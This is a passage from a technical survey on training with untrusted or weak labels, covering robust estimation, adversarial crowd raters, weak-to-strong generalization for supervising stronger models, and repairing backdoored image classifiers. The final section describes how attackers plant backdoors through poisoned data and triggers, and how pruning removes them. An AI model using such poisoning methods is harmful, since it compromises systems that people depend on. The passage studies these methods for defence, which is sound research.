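untrusted points, where $C$ is a constant. In the example, $L$ is about 2,200 and $\exp(L)$ is about $10^{947}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The computing time likewise grows as the exponential of an exponential in $\log^2(1/\alpha)/\varepsilon^2$. For fixed $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, both costs are polynomial in $d$, which is what theorists usually mean by an efficient algorithm. The algorithm first finds a subspace, with a dimension that doesn't depend on $d$, that nearly contains the true mean. It then searches that subspace exhaustively.

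### What the genuine data must look like

Untrusted data help in these theorems only because the genuine data have a limited spread in every direction. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, worked out what happens when we know only that the genuine points lie within a ball of radius $r$. In their model, point $i$ is corrupted with a known probability $\lambda_i$. The smallest squared error that any estimator can guarantee is, up to a constant factor,

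$$r^2\min_{t}\left(\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2\right),$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of points with $\lambda_i\le t$. An estimator can achieve it by choosing a threshold $t$, discarding every point more likely than that to be corrupted, and averaging the rest.

The semi-verified model corresponds to $\lambda_i=0$ for the trusted points and $\lambda_i=1-\alpha$ for the others. If $\alpha$ is 1/4, keeping the untrusted points gives a squared error of at least $0.56r^2$, while discarding them gives $r^2/k$, where $k$ is the number of trusted points. Discarding them is therefore better once there are two trusted points, and using the untrusted data more cleverly could gain only a constant factor. The genuine points in a ball may spread all the way across it in one direction, so bad points can shift the average a long way without looking like outliers.

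This doesn't contradict the results for Gaussians. In 10,000 dimensions, most points from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 lie about 100 units from the centre, but the distribution extends only a few units in any single direction, so a bad cluster ten units away is easy to notice. How best to combine trusted and very dirty data is still unsettled, even for Gaussians. Chaudhuri and colleagues' upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and they apply only when there are enough relatively clean points to estimate the mean reasonably well.

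### A manager and an unreliable crowd

Crowdsourced data have a structure that a pile of anonymous points lacks, since each rater judges many items. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, considered $n$ raters and $n$ items. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude. A manager wants to pick out the best fraction $\beta$ of the items and can personally rate a few of them. For the chosen items to be at most $\varepsilon$ worse on average than the truly best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, it is enough for the manager to rate about

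$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}$$

items and for each rater to rate about $1/(\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4)$. Neither number grows with $n$.

Reliable raters roughly agree on which items are best, even if some are harsher than others, so they form one large cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ clusters of that size can exist, and the manager's ratings identify the right one. Two raters will rarely have rated the same item, so the algorithm first fills in the missing ratings by looking for a table in which many raters share the same favourites.

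The manager has to rate some items if fewer than half of the raters are reliable, because dishonest raters could imitate the reliable ones exactly, except with the items shuffled. The dishonest raters would then agree with one another as well as the reliable raters do, which is the two-cluster problem again.

Suppose that 40% of raters are reliable ($\alpha=0.4$), half of the items are good ($\beta=0.5$), and $\varepsilon=0.2$. With constants dropped, the manager rates about 160 items and each rater about 20,000. There are as many raters as items, so every item receives about 20,000 ratings. The manager's 160 ratings are close to the minimum, because when $\alpha\le\beta$ the manager needs at least about $1/(\beta\varepsilon^2)$, which is 50 here. Steinhardt and colleagues think each rater could probably rate fewer items.

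The same approach can produce labels for training a classifier. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, studied yes-or-no labels from a crowd in which most workers may be adversarial. Majority voting can fail even without malice. In an example they cite, more than 60% of respondents confidently gave the wrong answer when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. In their model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are good and mislabel any given input with probability at most $\eta$. At most a fraction $1-(1-\eta)\alpha$ of the crowd can then agree on a wrong answer.

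If 20% of workers are good and $\eta$ is 1%, that limit is 80.2%. When a larger share of workers agrees on a label, the label must be right. Otherwise, the algorithm asks a trusted expert and drops the workers who got it wrong. Each answer then came from at least 19.8% of the workers, so every question to the expert removes at least that share of those remaining. This is why the number of expert answers depends on $\alpha$ but not on how many inputs need labels.

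The method requires good workers to be very accurate, with $\eta<\alpha/16$, because otherwise it would too often drop them along with the adversaries. It also assumes that only the labels are corrupt, so the theorem doesn't cover an adversary who can plant new inputs.

### When the reliable share is tiny

A group can be recoverable even when it makes up less than a thousandth of the data. *A Data Prism* (Meister and Valiant, 2017) gives the example of a market survey in which each customer says whether they like a few products. Years later, someone wants to know what students like, but the survey didn't record who was a student. The other customers answered honestly, but their answers are untrusted data for learning what students like. The researcher then hires a handful of students to rate some products, and their answers are the verified data.

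Suppose each customer rated two products and students all have the same tastes. Any pair of products has four possible answers. If exactly a quarter of customers are students, the others could answer so that all four are equally common, and the survey would contain no information. If the students' share is any larger, their answer must appear more than a quarter of the time. At least one of the other answers then appears less than a quarter of the time, so we can rule it out. Repeating this for every pair of products leaves a limited number of substantially different possible sets of student tastes, and we can use the verified ratings to choose among them.

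When each customer rates $r$ products and each student departs from the shared tastes with probability $p$, the condition is

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

With ten products each and no such departures, the students can be as few as 1 in 1,024. If $p$ is 0.1, they must be more than 1 in 357. Meister and Valiant prove that this condition can't be relaxed.

Such small values of $\alpha$ require surveying more than $n^r$ customers for $n$ products. For 1,000 products, that is more than a million customers if each rates two, and more than $10^{30}$ if each rates ten. The number of verified ratings doesn't depend on $n$, but it can still be large. With $r = 10$, a 5% error rate in the final answers and a 5% chance of failure, the fast algorithm needs roughly 63 million verified ratings, ignoring constant factors. A much slower algorithm needs about 660.

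A small verified set can recover most of what students think, but only if we allow a few wrong answers, because it can't reliably locate a single exception. Suppose the survey establishes only that no pair contains two products students dislike. Students might then dislike one product or none, and finding out which would require verifying nearly all $n$ products.

### From means to neural networks

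The main theorem of Charikar and colleagues applies to any model trained by minimising a convex loss (roughly, one whose graph has a single valley), not just to estimating means. The untrusted data narrow the possible parameters from a ball to a much thinner ellipse. When the loss depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, one verified example can then be enough to choose parameters within the ellipse. If the ball has radius $r$, the error scales with $r/\sqrt{\alpha}$, whereas without the untrusted data it would scale with $r\sqrt{d}$. In the running example, those are $2r$ and $100r$.

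For linear classifiers, however, even the better bound is useless. It allows the loss to exceed the best possible by about $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 2 if a quarter of the examples are genuine, while a classifier with all its weights set to zero has a loss of only $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Deep feature reweighting fits its final layer by logistic regression, which is a form of linear classification, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for even that simple correction. Part of the obstacle is computational. Charikar and colleagues note that learning a linear classifier is NP-hard, and so probably infeasible in the worst case, when any fixed fraction of the data is adversarial.

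Zeng and Shen do cover classifiers, including nonlinear ones, because they can ask many workers about the same input. But they assume some efficient algorithm would learn the task from correct labels. The number of inputs the crowd must label also grows with the model's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility that is very large for a deep network.

Training a whole network is further from what the theorems cover. Its loss isn't convex, and the features change during training, so bad data can influence the features needed to distinguish it from good data. The retailer could avoid this by freezing a network pretrained on other data and using the theorem on means to estimate the average features of each kind of clothing. A new picture would then get the label of the nearest average. The guarantee would cover only the averages, and only if the features of genuine pictures had a limited spread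 in every direction. The retailer would also have to give the algorithm a lower bound on $\alpha$, which it could estimate by checking a random sample. If 30% of the pictures labelled "coat" really show coats, checking fifty of them would put that share between about 18% and 45%.

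## Strong models, weak labels and a limited budget for good ones

The guarantees for adversarial data don't account for what a model learned before it was trained on the untrusted labels. If a large pretrained language model can already answer the questions in a dataset, the labels only need to elicit that knowledge, and fairly inaccurate labels might be enough.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) without giving the strong model any trusted labels. They were concerned about future models whose output people can't judge reliably, and their experiments used a small model in place of a person.

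1. Fine-tune a small model on the true labels of half the dataset, and use it to label the other half.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on these weak labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate the best it can do.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{small model}}{\text{large model with true labels}-\text{small model}}.$$

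If the small model is right 70% of the time, the student 80%, and the large model with true labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied the small model exactly would recover none of it.

The pretrained models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The results varied widely by task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning | Most helpful change |
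|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, with yes-or-no labels | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | confidence loss: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
| Chess puzzles | near 0% with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were close in size | training a chain of models of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first training on the text of the responses: 10 to 20 points more |

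A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and developers use its predictions to train assistants such as ChatGPT. The poor result on reward modeling is worrying because, of the three tasks, reward modeling is the closest to how developers use human judgment.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its labels. It replaces the weak label $f_w(x)$ with the target

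$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f(x),$$

where $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 during training, which gave the student's prediction three times the weight of the weak label. The method works only if the student is already right more often than its supervisor on the examples where they differ. It did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried it with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student. It raised the gap recovered from 46% to 61% on science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the student ended up less accurate than GPT-2.

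### Where true labels came in

The student never trained on true labels, but the small model that supervised it did. For chess, these were the correct solutions to 50,000 puzzles. The large model could have been trained directly on the same solutions, presumably with about the same result as in step 3. The experiments therefore simulate an imperfect supervisor but don't show how to use fewer true labels. In a real application, the weak labels would have to come from a source that needs few verified examples, such as a non-expert or a keyword rule.

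Burns and colleagues also used true labels to develop their methods, checking students against them many times, although they held out the largest model and about half of the language datasets. The confidence loss also required knowing that the two classes were equally common, because it set the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "yes".

The ability to do these tasks may also have been unusually easy to elicit. Pretraining text probably included questions much like those in the language datasets. On many of the seven datasets tested, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples was competitive with fine-tuning them. On chess, some students trained by a much weaker supervisor did worse than the same models without fine-tuning.

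### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited weak labels and enough training, a student would learn to predict exactly what its supervisor would answer, and the gap recovered would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen when the supervisor was much smaller than the student. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then fell before it had gone through the data once. On the language datasets, stopping when accuracy on the true labels peaked recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked.

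They treated stopping by true labels as cheating, since the student was supposed to have none. But someone with a small trusted set can legitimately use it to decide when to stop. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that about 30 clean labels per class, used only for tuning, restored most of the benefit of methods for weak labels. The 10 and 15 points are probably slightly optimistic, because choosing the best of many noisy test scores overstates the result.

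Students don't copy every mistake equally. The larger the student, the less often it agreed with its supervisor's errors, even though it had more capacity to fit them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer an explanation. They proved that, under certain conditions,

$$\text{err}(\text{student},\text{truth})\le\text{err}(\text{weak},\text{truth})-\text{err}(\text{student},\text{weak}),$$

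where err is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. The last term is the misfit, the amount by which the student fails to reproduce its labels. If the weak model's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof treats each possible predictor as a point, and the average squared difference between two predictors as the squared distance between their points. The theorem assumes that the set of points fine-tuning can reach includes the truth and is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members. Training on unlimited weak labels finds the point in this set closest to the weak model. At that point, the directions to the weak model and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak model to the truth is then at least the sum of the squared distances from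 that point to each of them, which is the inequality above.

The set is convex when training changes only the final linear layer, but not when it changes the whole network. The bound has extra error terms if the truth lies slightly outside the set or the number of weak labels is limited. A large misfit could also mean that the student cannot do the task.

The earlier program labels every long coat "dress". A large student model can easily learn that rule, so the misfit is close to zero and the student repeats the mistake. If the program's errors on coats are instead mostly unrelated to what the pictures show, the student can't fit them and improves on its labels. The retailer can measure the misfit without trusted labels, but it only indicates how much the student improved on the program. To know the student's accuracy, the retailer also needs the program's error rate, which requires trusted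 labels.

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, study which examples let a strong model outperform the weak model that labelled its training data. For example, a weak model might recognise coats only by their buttons, while a strong model could also recognise them by their cut. When a picture shows both features, the weak model's label is usually right, and the strong model can learn from it what the cut of a coat looks like. When the buttons are hidden, the label is unreliable. The amount of useful data for learning about cut is therefore the number of pictures that show both features, however many other weak labels there are. In a simulation, a strong model trained on data with very few such examples did poorly and sometimes got worse even at the easy cases. As their share grew, its accuracy approached that of a model trained on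 true labels.

Shin and colleagues also propose a way to decide where to collect more data without extra trusted labels. Their algorithm first selects examples on which the weak model has low confidence, which it assumes contain only the hard feature. Among the remaining examples, it finds those whose features resemble those of the first group and treats them as containing both the easy and hard features. It then draws more data from the sources that seem to have the highest share of these examples, while occasionally trying the others.

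### Rewriting the weak labels

If the strong model is more capable than its supervisor, it could improve the labels before training on them. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A statistical framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, tested this by teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, using answers from a much smaller model, Falcon 7B. These answers had the right style but contained factual errors, such as that John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When GPT-3.5 was shown several of them and asked the same question, it answered in pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. Fine-tuning on such rewritten answers, which they call refinement, should teach the style without the mistakes.

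They also proved that plain fine-tuning falls short in a simplified setting. The strong model answers in the wanted style with probability $w_1$ and in another style with probability $w_2$, and the weak labels have the wanted style plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If fine-tuning follows the labels closely, its error is about $\sigma^2$, because it reproduces the noise. If it barely changes the model, its error is about $w_2^2\delta^2$, where $\delta^2$ is the average squared difference between the two styles. Refinement's error falls exponentially with the number of weak examples in the prompt.

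This result is weaker evidence against plain fine-tuning than it may seem. The simplified model fits each prompt separately, so random label errors can't cancel out across prompts, whereas they partly do when one network learns from all the labels. The lower bound on the error can also be far smaller for intermediate amounts of fine-tuning than at either extreme.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a second paper with the same lead author, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about refinement. It allows the weak labels to have systematic errors that the strong model doesn't expect. When the strong model reads such labels in a prompt, it may misjudge which style or method they represent and keep giving some weight to the wrong one. The paper proves that both plain fine-tuning and refinement then leave an error that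 unlimited weak data can't remove.

They did find a procedure that converges on the right answer in their framework. It divides the strong model's own outputs into clusters, finds the cluster that most resembles the weak labels, and fine-tunes the model on that cluster alone. The weak labels only select a cluster, so their mistakes never enter the training data. When the researchers tried to teach GPT-4o-mini a persona, fine-tuning on weak labels reduced accuracy, refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona, and the clustering procedure did well on both. But the procedure only works if the right behaviour forms a recognisable cluster among the strong model's outputs, and the researchers doubt it would be practical for tasks like mathematical reasoning.

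People can also take part in the rewriting. Developers usually train an assistant on demonstrations, which are examples of good responses, and then on comparisons, in which someone picks the better of two responses. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small models to produce unreliable versions of both. The tasks were solving mathematics problems, writing database queries and following instructions safely. Models trained on the unreliable demonstrations did better than the small models that wrote them. Further training on the unreliable comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, improved the models little or not at all and sometimes made them worse.

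DPO penalises a model for moving far from where it started. When Ye and colleagues made the penalty small, the model learned to satisfy the mistaken comparisons, and when they made it large, the model couldn't change enough to unlearn the errors from the demonstrations. They used the comparisons to repair the demonstrations instead. For each demonstration, the trained model writes an alternative, which replaces the original if the supervisor prefers it. They then retrain the model on the updated set and repeat the process. This method beat DPO on all three tasks and in a study where people working under time pressure wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons. DPO improved the model when the comparisons were always correct, so its failure was due to unreliable supervision.

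### Ten weak labels or one good one

None of these methods reliably removes systematic errors from weak labels, so it seems natural to buy some good labels as well. Burns and colleagues report an early sign that weak labels make good ones more useful. On a subset of their language datasets, they froze the pretrained model, fitted a new final layer to true labels, and got an average accuracy of 72%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the final layer to true ones, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. As in deep feature reweighting, the model trained on flawed labels had learned better features than its predictions suggested.

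Mallen and Belrose studied how to spend a labeling budget when a good label costs $1 and a weak one $0.10. The dollars are fictitious, and the real cost of a good label could be far higher. The weak labels came from a small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, and the strong model was Llama-3 8B. The researchers fine-tuned the strong model first on weak labels and then on a separate set of good ones, stopping each stage when accuracy on held-out labels of the same kind stopped improving. Those held-out labels counted towards the budget.

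The best way to spend the money depended on the size of the budget.

- **Quantity-dominant.** With about $64 or less, all of it should go on weak labels. Sixty-four good labels are too few to train the model, while 640 weak ones at least move it in the right direction.
- **Mixed.** With $256 to $512, it is best to buy both. After enough weak labels, the model has learned most of what they can teach, and the next dollar does more good if it buys a good label.
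- **Quality-dominant.** From roughly $1,000, the buyer can afford enough good labels to train the model fully, and weak ones add little or nothing.

The boundaries are approximate and vary between tasks. The table gives the average accuracy of the best mixture within each budget, on three tasks that test everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. The final column gives an upper limit on the accuracy achievable with good labels alone. It isn't in the paper in this form, but follows from a version of the experiment in which weak labels cost $0.50, because the best mixture there can't be worse than good labels alone.

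| Budget | Accuracy, weak then good labels | Weak share of labels | Accuracy with good labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | at most 56% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | at most 63% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 80% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 87% |

The weak share is a share of the labels, not of the spending. If the buyer spends the full $257, a 90% share means about 1,200 weak labels for $122 and 135 good ones for $135. At $1,025, a 30% share means about 420 weak labels for $42, and they raise accuracy by 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

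With a budget of $257, using weak labels raised accuracy by at least 14 points over spending everything on good labels. This is much more than the gains of less than 1% that Zhu and colleagues usually found with 50 clean examples per class. Part of the difference may be that the baseline trained only on good labels used them inefficiently. When Mallen and Belrose added two solved examples to the prompt during fine-tuning, accuracy with $257 of good labels alone reached 73%, although it varied by 10 points between runs. The best mixture with the same kind of prompt reached 77%. The budget at which weak labels stop being worthwhile therefore depends on how efficiently the training method uses good ones.

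Better weak labels also shrink the mixed regime. When the weak labels came from a 4-billion-parameter model, they worked well enough alone that adding good ones helped less. Lowering the price of weak labels has less effect once there are enough of them. In a variant of the method with a confidence loss, cutting their price from ten cents to one cent left accuracy at 76% for a budget of $257.

The budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 true labels the researchers used to train the weak labeller. Those labels would cost $8,000, about twice the largest budget in the table, and a buyer who had them would do better to train the strong model on them. The pool of weak labels also included the weak labeller's answers on those 8,000 examples, where it was probably more accurate than on new ones. The results apply most directly to weak labels that don't depend on a large verified set, such as the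 retailer's labels from sellers' text.

### Getting more from each good label

Adding two solved examples to the prompt was the most useful refinement of the method. It raised accuracy from 70% to 75% on a $65 budget and from 82% to 84% on a $1,025 budget. Those two examples could have weak labels, since label quality mattered much less there than in the fine-tuning data. Mallen and Belrose think the examples in the prompt make the task more prominent in the model's internal activity, so fine-tuning needs fewer labels to find it.

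Prompting with a few weakly labelled examples, without fine-tuning, gave 58% for $5. This was the best option for the smallest budgets, but spending more didn't improve the result.

Another option is to choose which examples to label. In uncertainty sampling, the model first trains on weak labels, and the good labels then go to the examples where its predicted probability is closest to 50%. SELF similarly selects images by disagreement between two copies of a network. Uncertainty sampling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257, a gain about as large as the variation between runs, and made no difference at $1,025 or $4,097. The experts also can't start labelling until the first stage of training is over, which could slow a real project considerably.

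All of these tasks have yes-or-no answers, and accuracy on them is below 90%. Mallen and Belrose say they don't know what would happen if a model needed more than 99% accuracy. Good labels might then matter more, because they settle borderline cases, or less, if the model already has a clear representation of the task.

### Larger models need fewer labels

Mallen and Belrose repeated the experiment with three models on MMLU, a set of exam questions covering many subjects, again with yes-or-no labels. The weak labels, from an older model called davinci-002, were 70.2% accurate. With 256 or 1,024 good labels, they could not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they could bring out most of what Llama-3 70B knew, which has almost nine times as many parameters. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten good examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service would accept, so they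 never found a budget at which weak labels would have helped it.

The researchers list several reasons not to credit this result to size alone. OpenAI's service may include its own optimisations. The Llama models had to learn a new final layer from random weights, whereas GPT-4o-mini kept its existing one, and the researchers compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". OpenAI had also already trained GPT-4o-mini as an assistant, which may have made its ability to answer exam questions especially easy to elicit. They say there is only weak evidence that larger models need fewer labels.

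The comparison between the two Llama models is cleaner because they went through the same procedure, but it covers only one task and two sizes. Its result agrees with Burns and colleagues' finding that five-example prompts were much more effective for their largest models than for smaller ones. If the trend holds, larger models still have a mixed regime, but at smaller budgets. However, ten examples can only elicit abilities a model already has, so they would help little with a task that pretraining hadn't covered.

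### How fast error can fall

Another way to measure the value of weak labels is by how quickly error falls as the number of good labels grows. *Strength from Weakness* (Robinson, Jegelka and Sra, 2020) studies a two-step method that learns features from $m$ weak labels, then uses those features as extra inputs to a second model fitted to $n$ good labels. The paper's theory concerns the excess error, which is how much worse the result is than the best model this method could produce with unlimited data.

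With good labels alone, the usual guarantee is that excess error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. Making it ten times smaller then takes a hundred times as many labels. Robinson and colleagues proved that weak labels can improve this to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors, so that ten times as many good labels are enough. If error on the weak task falls as $m^{-\alpha}$ and the number of weak labels grows as $n^{\beta}$, the excess error is roughly

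$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n^{\alpha\beta}}.$$

Usually $\alpha$ is 1/2, so reaching $1/n$ requires $\beta=2$, meaning the number of weak labels must grow with the square of the number of good ones. If it grows only in proportion, the bound stays at $1/\sqrt n$. These rates apply when the weak labels are categories. If they are continuous numbers, the number of weak labels must grow as $n^4$ to reach $1/n$.

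The weak and the true task also have to be closely related. One condition is that changes to the features that don't affect the weak task have little effect on the true one. The other, called the central condition, assumes that some set of features is good for both tasks. With those features, the best predictor $f^*$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\eta(\ell_f-\ell_{f^*})}\right]\le 1$$

for every alternative $f$, where $\ell$ is the loss on an example and $\eta$ is a positive constant. An alternative can do better than $f^*$ on some examples, but the chance that it does much better has to be exponentially small. This tends to hold when the features almost determine the true label.

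The number of good labels needed grows with the number of parameters in the second model, but not with the complexity of the model that learns the features. Last-layer retraining has the same advantage.

In experiments with images, Robinson and colleagues estimated the exponent $\gamma$ for which error falls as $n^{-\gamma}$.

| Task | Weak labels | $\gamma$ with good labels alone | $\gamma$ with weak labels growing as $n^2$ |
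|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | a network with 90% accuracy | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | random errors in about 10% of labels | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 broad categories instead of 100 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| MNIST digits | five groups instead of ten digits | 0.89 | 1.52 |

Doubling the number of good labels reduces the error by about 27% with an exponent of 0.46, and by about 49% with an exponent of 0.97. But every doubling of the good labels came with about four times as many weak ones, and part of the improvement must be due to those. A team with a fixed set of weak labels shouldn't expect its error to keep falling this fast.

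The fast rate can also cost more than the slow one. Suppose we have 100 good labels and want the excess error to be ten times smaller. At the slow rate, that takes 10,000 good labels, or $10,000 at the prices above. At the fast rate, 1,000 good labels are enough, but if we need $n^2$ weak labels for $n$ good ones, we must also buy a million weak labels for $100,000. Ignoring constants, the weak labels would have to cost less than about one cent each for the fast rate to save money. The retailer's million labels cost almost nothing, so they would be worth using if the network can still learn good features despite their errors.

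### Trusted labels from another task

Good labels are often expensive only for a particular task. If verified labels are plentiful for a similar task, they may help. Lang and colleagues trained a strong model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using school science questions with known answers from the ARC dataset. They then applied it to a new dataset with weak labels, and replaced the weak label with the model's own answer wherever the predicted chance of a correct answer was above 80%. They kept the other weak labels but adjusted them slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

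The table shows accuracy for a 14-billion-parameter student trained with weak labels from a 1.8-billion-parameter model. SciQ consists of science questions, and CosmosQA tests understanding of short stories.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model itself | 83.8% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Student on weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| Student on weak labels and ARC, without selection | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
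| Student with selected labels | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Student on true labels | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The selection recovered between 41% and 71% of the gap, compared with 18% to 45% for plain fine-tuning. But the student in the third row also trained on the verified ARC labels, without using them for selection, and got about three quarters of the improvement on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and only about a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit seems to come from extra training on trusted data from a related task, which the rival methods in the paper didn't have.

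Such labels transfer better to some tasks than to others. Lang and colleagues paired questions the model could answer with questions it couldn't, and measured how often the classifier trained on ARC gave the higher score to the question the model could answer. It did so 89% of the time on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, which is slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 69%, so the mathematics task needed trusted labels of its own.

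## Removing backdoors from image classifiers with few clean images

Wrong labels and weak labels cause errors on ordinary inputs, where a few hundred trusted examples can reveal them. A backdoor causes errors only when an input contains the attacker's trigger. Suppose some of the retailer's pictures have a small grey square in one corner, and all of those are labelled "scarf", whatever they show. A network trained on the million pictures can learn to classify ordinary clothing well and also to classify anything with a grey square as a scarf. The expert's two hundred trusted pictures contain no grey squares, so the network can classify them all correctly with the backdoor intact.

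*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes how attackers can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, using malicious training code or changing the model's weights directly. An attacker who poisons the data may relabel the planted images, as in the example. Other attackers add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. The trigger can be a visible patch, a faint pattern over the whole image, a slight warping, or something that differs from image to image.

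Researchers report both clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on ordinary images, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered images on which the backdoor works. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) planted six backdoors in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Attack success rates ranged from 93% to 100%, but clean accuracy was about 94% in every case and so did not reveal the backdoors.

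### Why fine-tuning on clean images often fails

The obvious repair is to fine-tune the network on the trusted images. To see why this may achieve little, take a single neuron that responds to the trigger. Its output is $h=\max(0,\,u\cdot x+b)$, where $x$ is what the neuron receives from the layer below, and it adds $vh$ to the score $s$ of the target class. Fine-tuning changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss $\ell$:

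$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,h,\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\,v\,x & \text{if } h>0,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } h=0.\end{cases}$$

On a clean image the neuron is inactive, so $h=0$ and both gradients are zero. The factor $\partial\ell/\partial s$ is also tiny on images the network already classifies correctly. The trusted images therefore produce almost no gradient to change the neuron during fine-tuning. It may still change incidentally, because updates to earlier layers alter its input.

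Such accidents are more common with more data or larger updates. One of Wu and Wang's six attacks, called Blend, mixes a faint random pattern into the whole image. Fine-tuning left its success rate at 100% with 50 clean images and 47% with 500, but only 0.9% with 5,000. Doubling the learning rate lowered the success rate with 500 images from 47% to 10%, but made no difference with 50. Other backdoors were much more fragile. Fine-tuning on 50 images cut the success rate of one attack with a varying trigger from 98% to 1.2%.

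### Pruning sensitive neurons

Pruning disables the neurons suspected of causing the backdoor behavior, rather than relying on fine-tuning to change them. Fine-pruning, an early version from 2018, removes the neurons in one late layer that are least active on clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network. But a neuron can also be inactive on clean images because it detects something rare and harmless.

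Wu and Wang looked for a better way to identify backdoor neurons. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by factors slightly above or below 1, chosen to reduce accuracy on clean images as much as possible. Networks with a backdoor lost accuracy more easily than normal ones, and most of their errors assigned images to the attacker's target class, even though no image contained a trigger. The perturbation had apparently activated the dormant neurons.

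Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, gives each neuron a mask between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. If $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of a network with $n$ neurons, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss on the clean images, the masks $m$ solve

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\left[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\right],$$

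where $\odot$ means that each neuron's mask multiplies all of its weights. The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation of size at most $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation looks for masks that keep the network accurate both with and without that perturbation, which tends to shrink the masks of sensitive neurons. At the end, the method sets the weights of every neuron with a mask below 0.2 to zero and leaves the others as they were. Against Blend, it pruned 233 of 4,810 neurons.

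ResNet-18, the network in these experiments, has 11 million weights but only 4,810 masks to learn. Wu and Wang say this is why so few images are enough. Each cell in the table gives attack success, then clean accuracy, averaged over the six attacks. Before repair, attack success averaged 97.6% and clean accuracy 94.0%.

| Repair | 5,000 clean images | 500 clean images | 50 clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
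| Fine-tuning | 2.1%, 87.1% | 12.4%, 90.5% | 43.6%, 88.9% |
| Fine-tuning, doubled learning rate | 1.7%, 85.3% | 3.0%, 87.0% | 24.2%, 79.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 2.2%, 86.7% | 21.3%, 92.0% | 34.2%, 90.4% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.9%, 93.5% | 1.2%, 92.5% | 2.1%, 87.5% |

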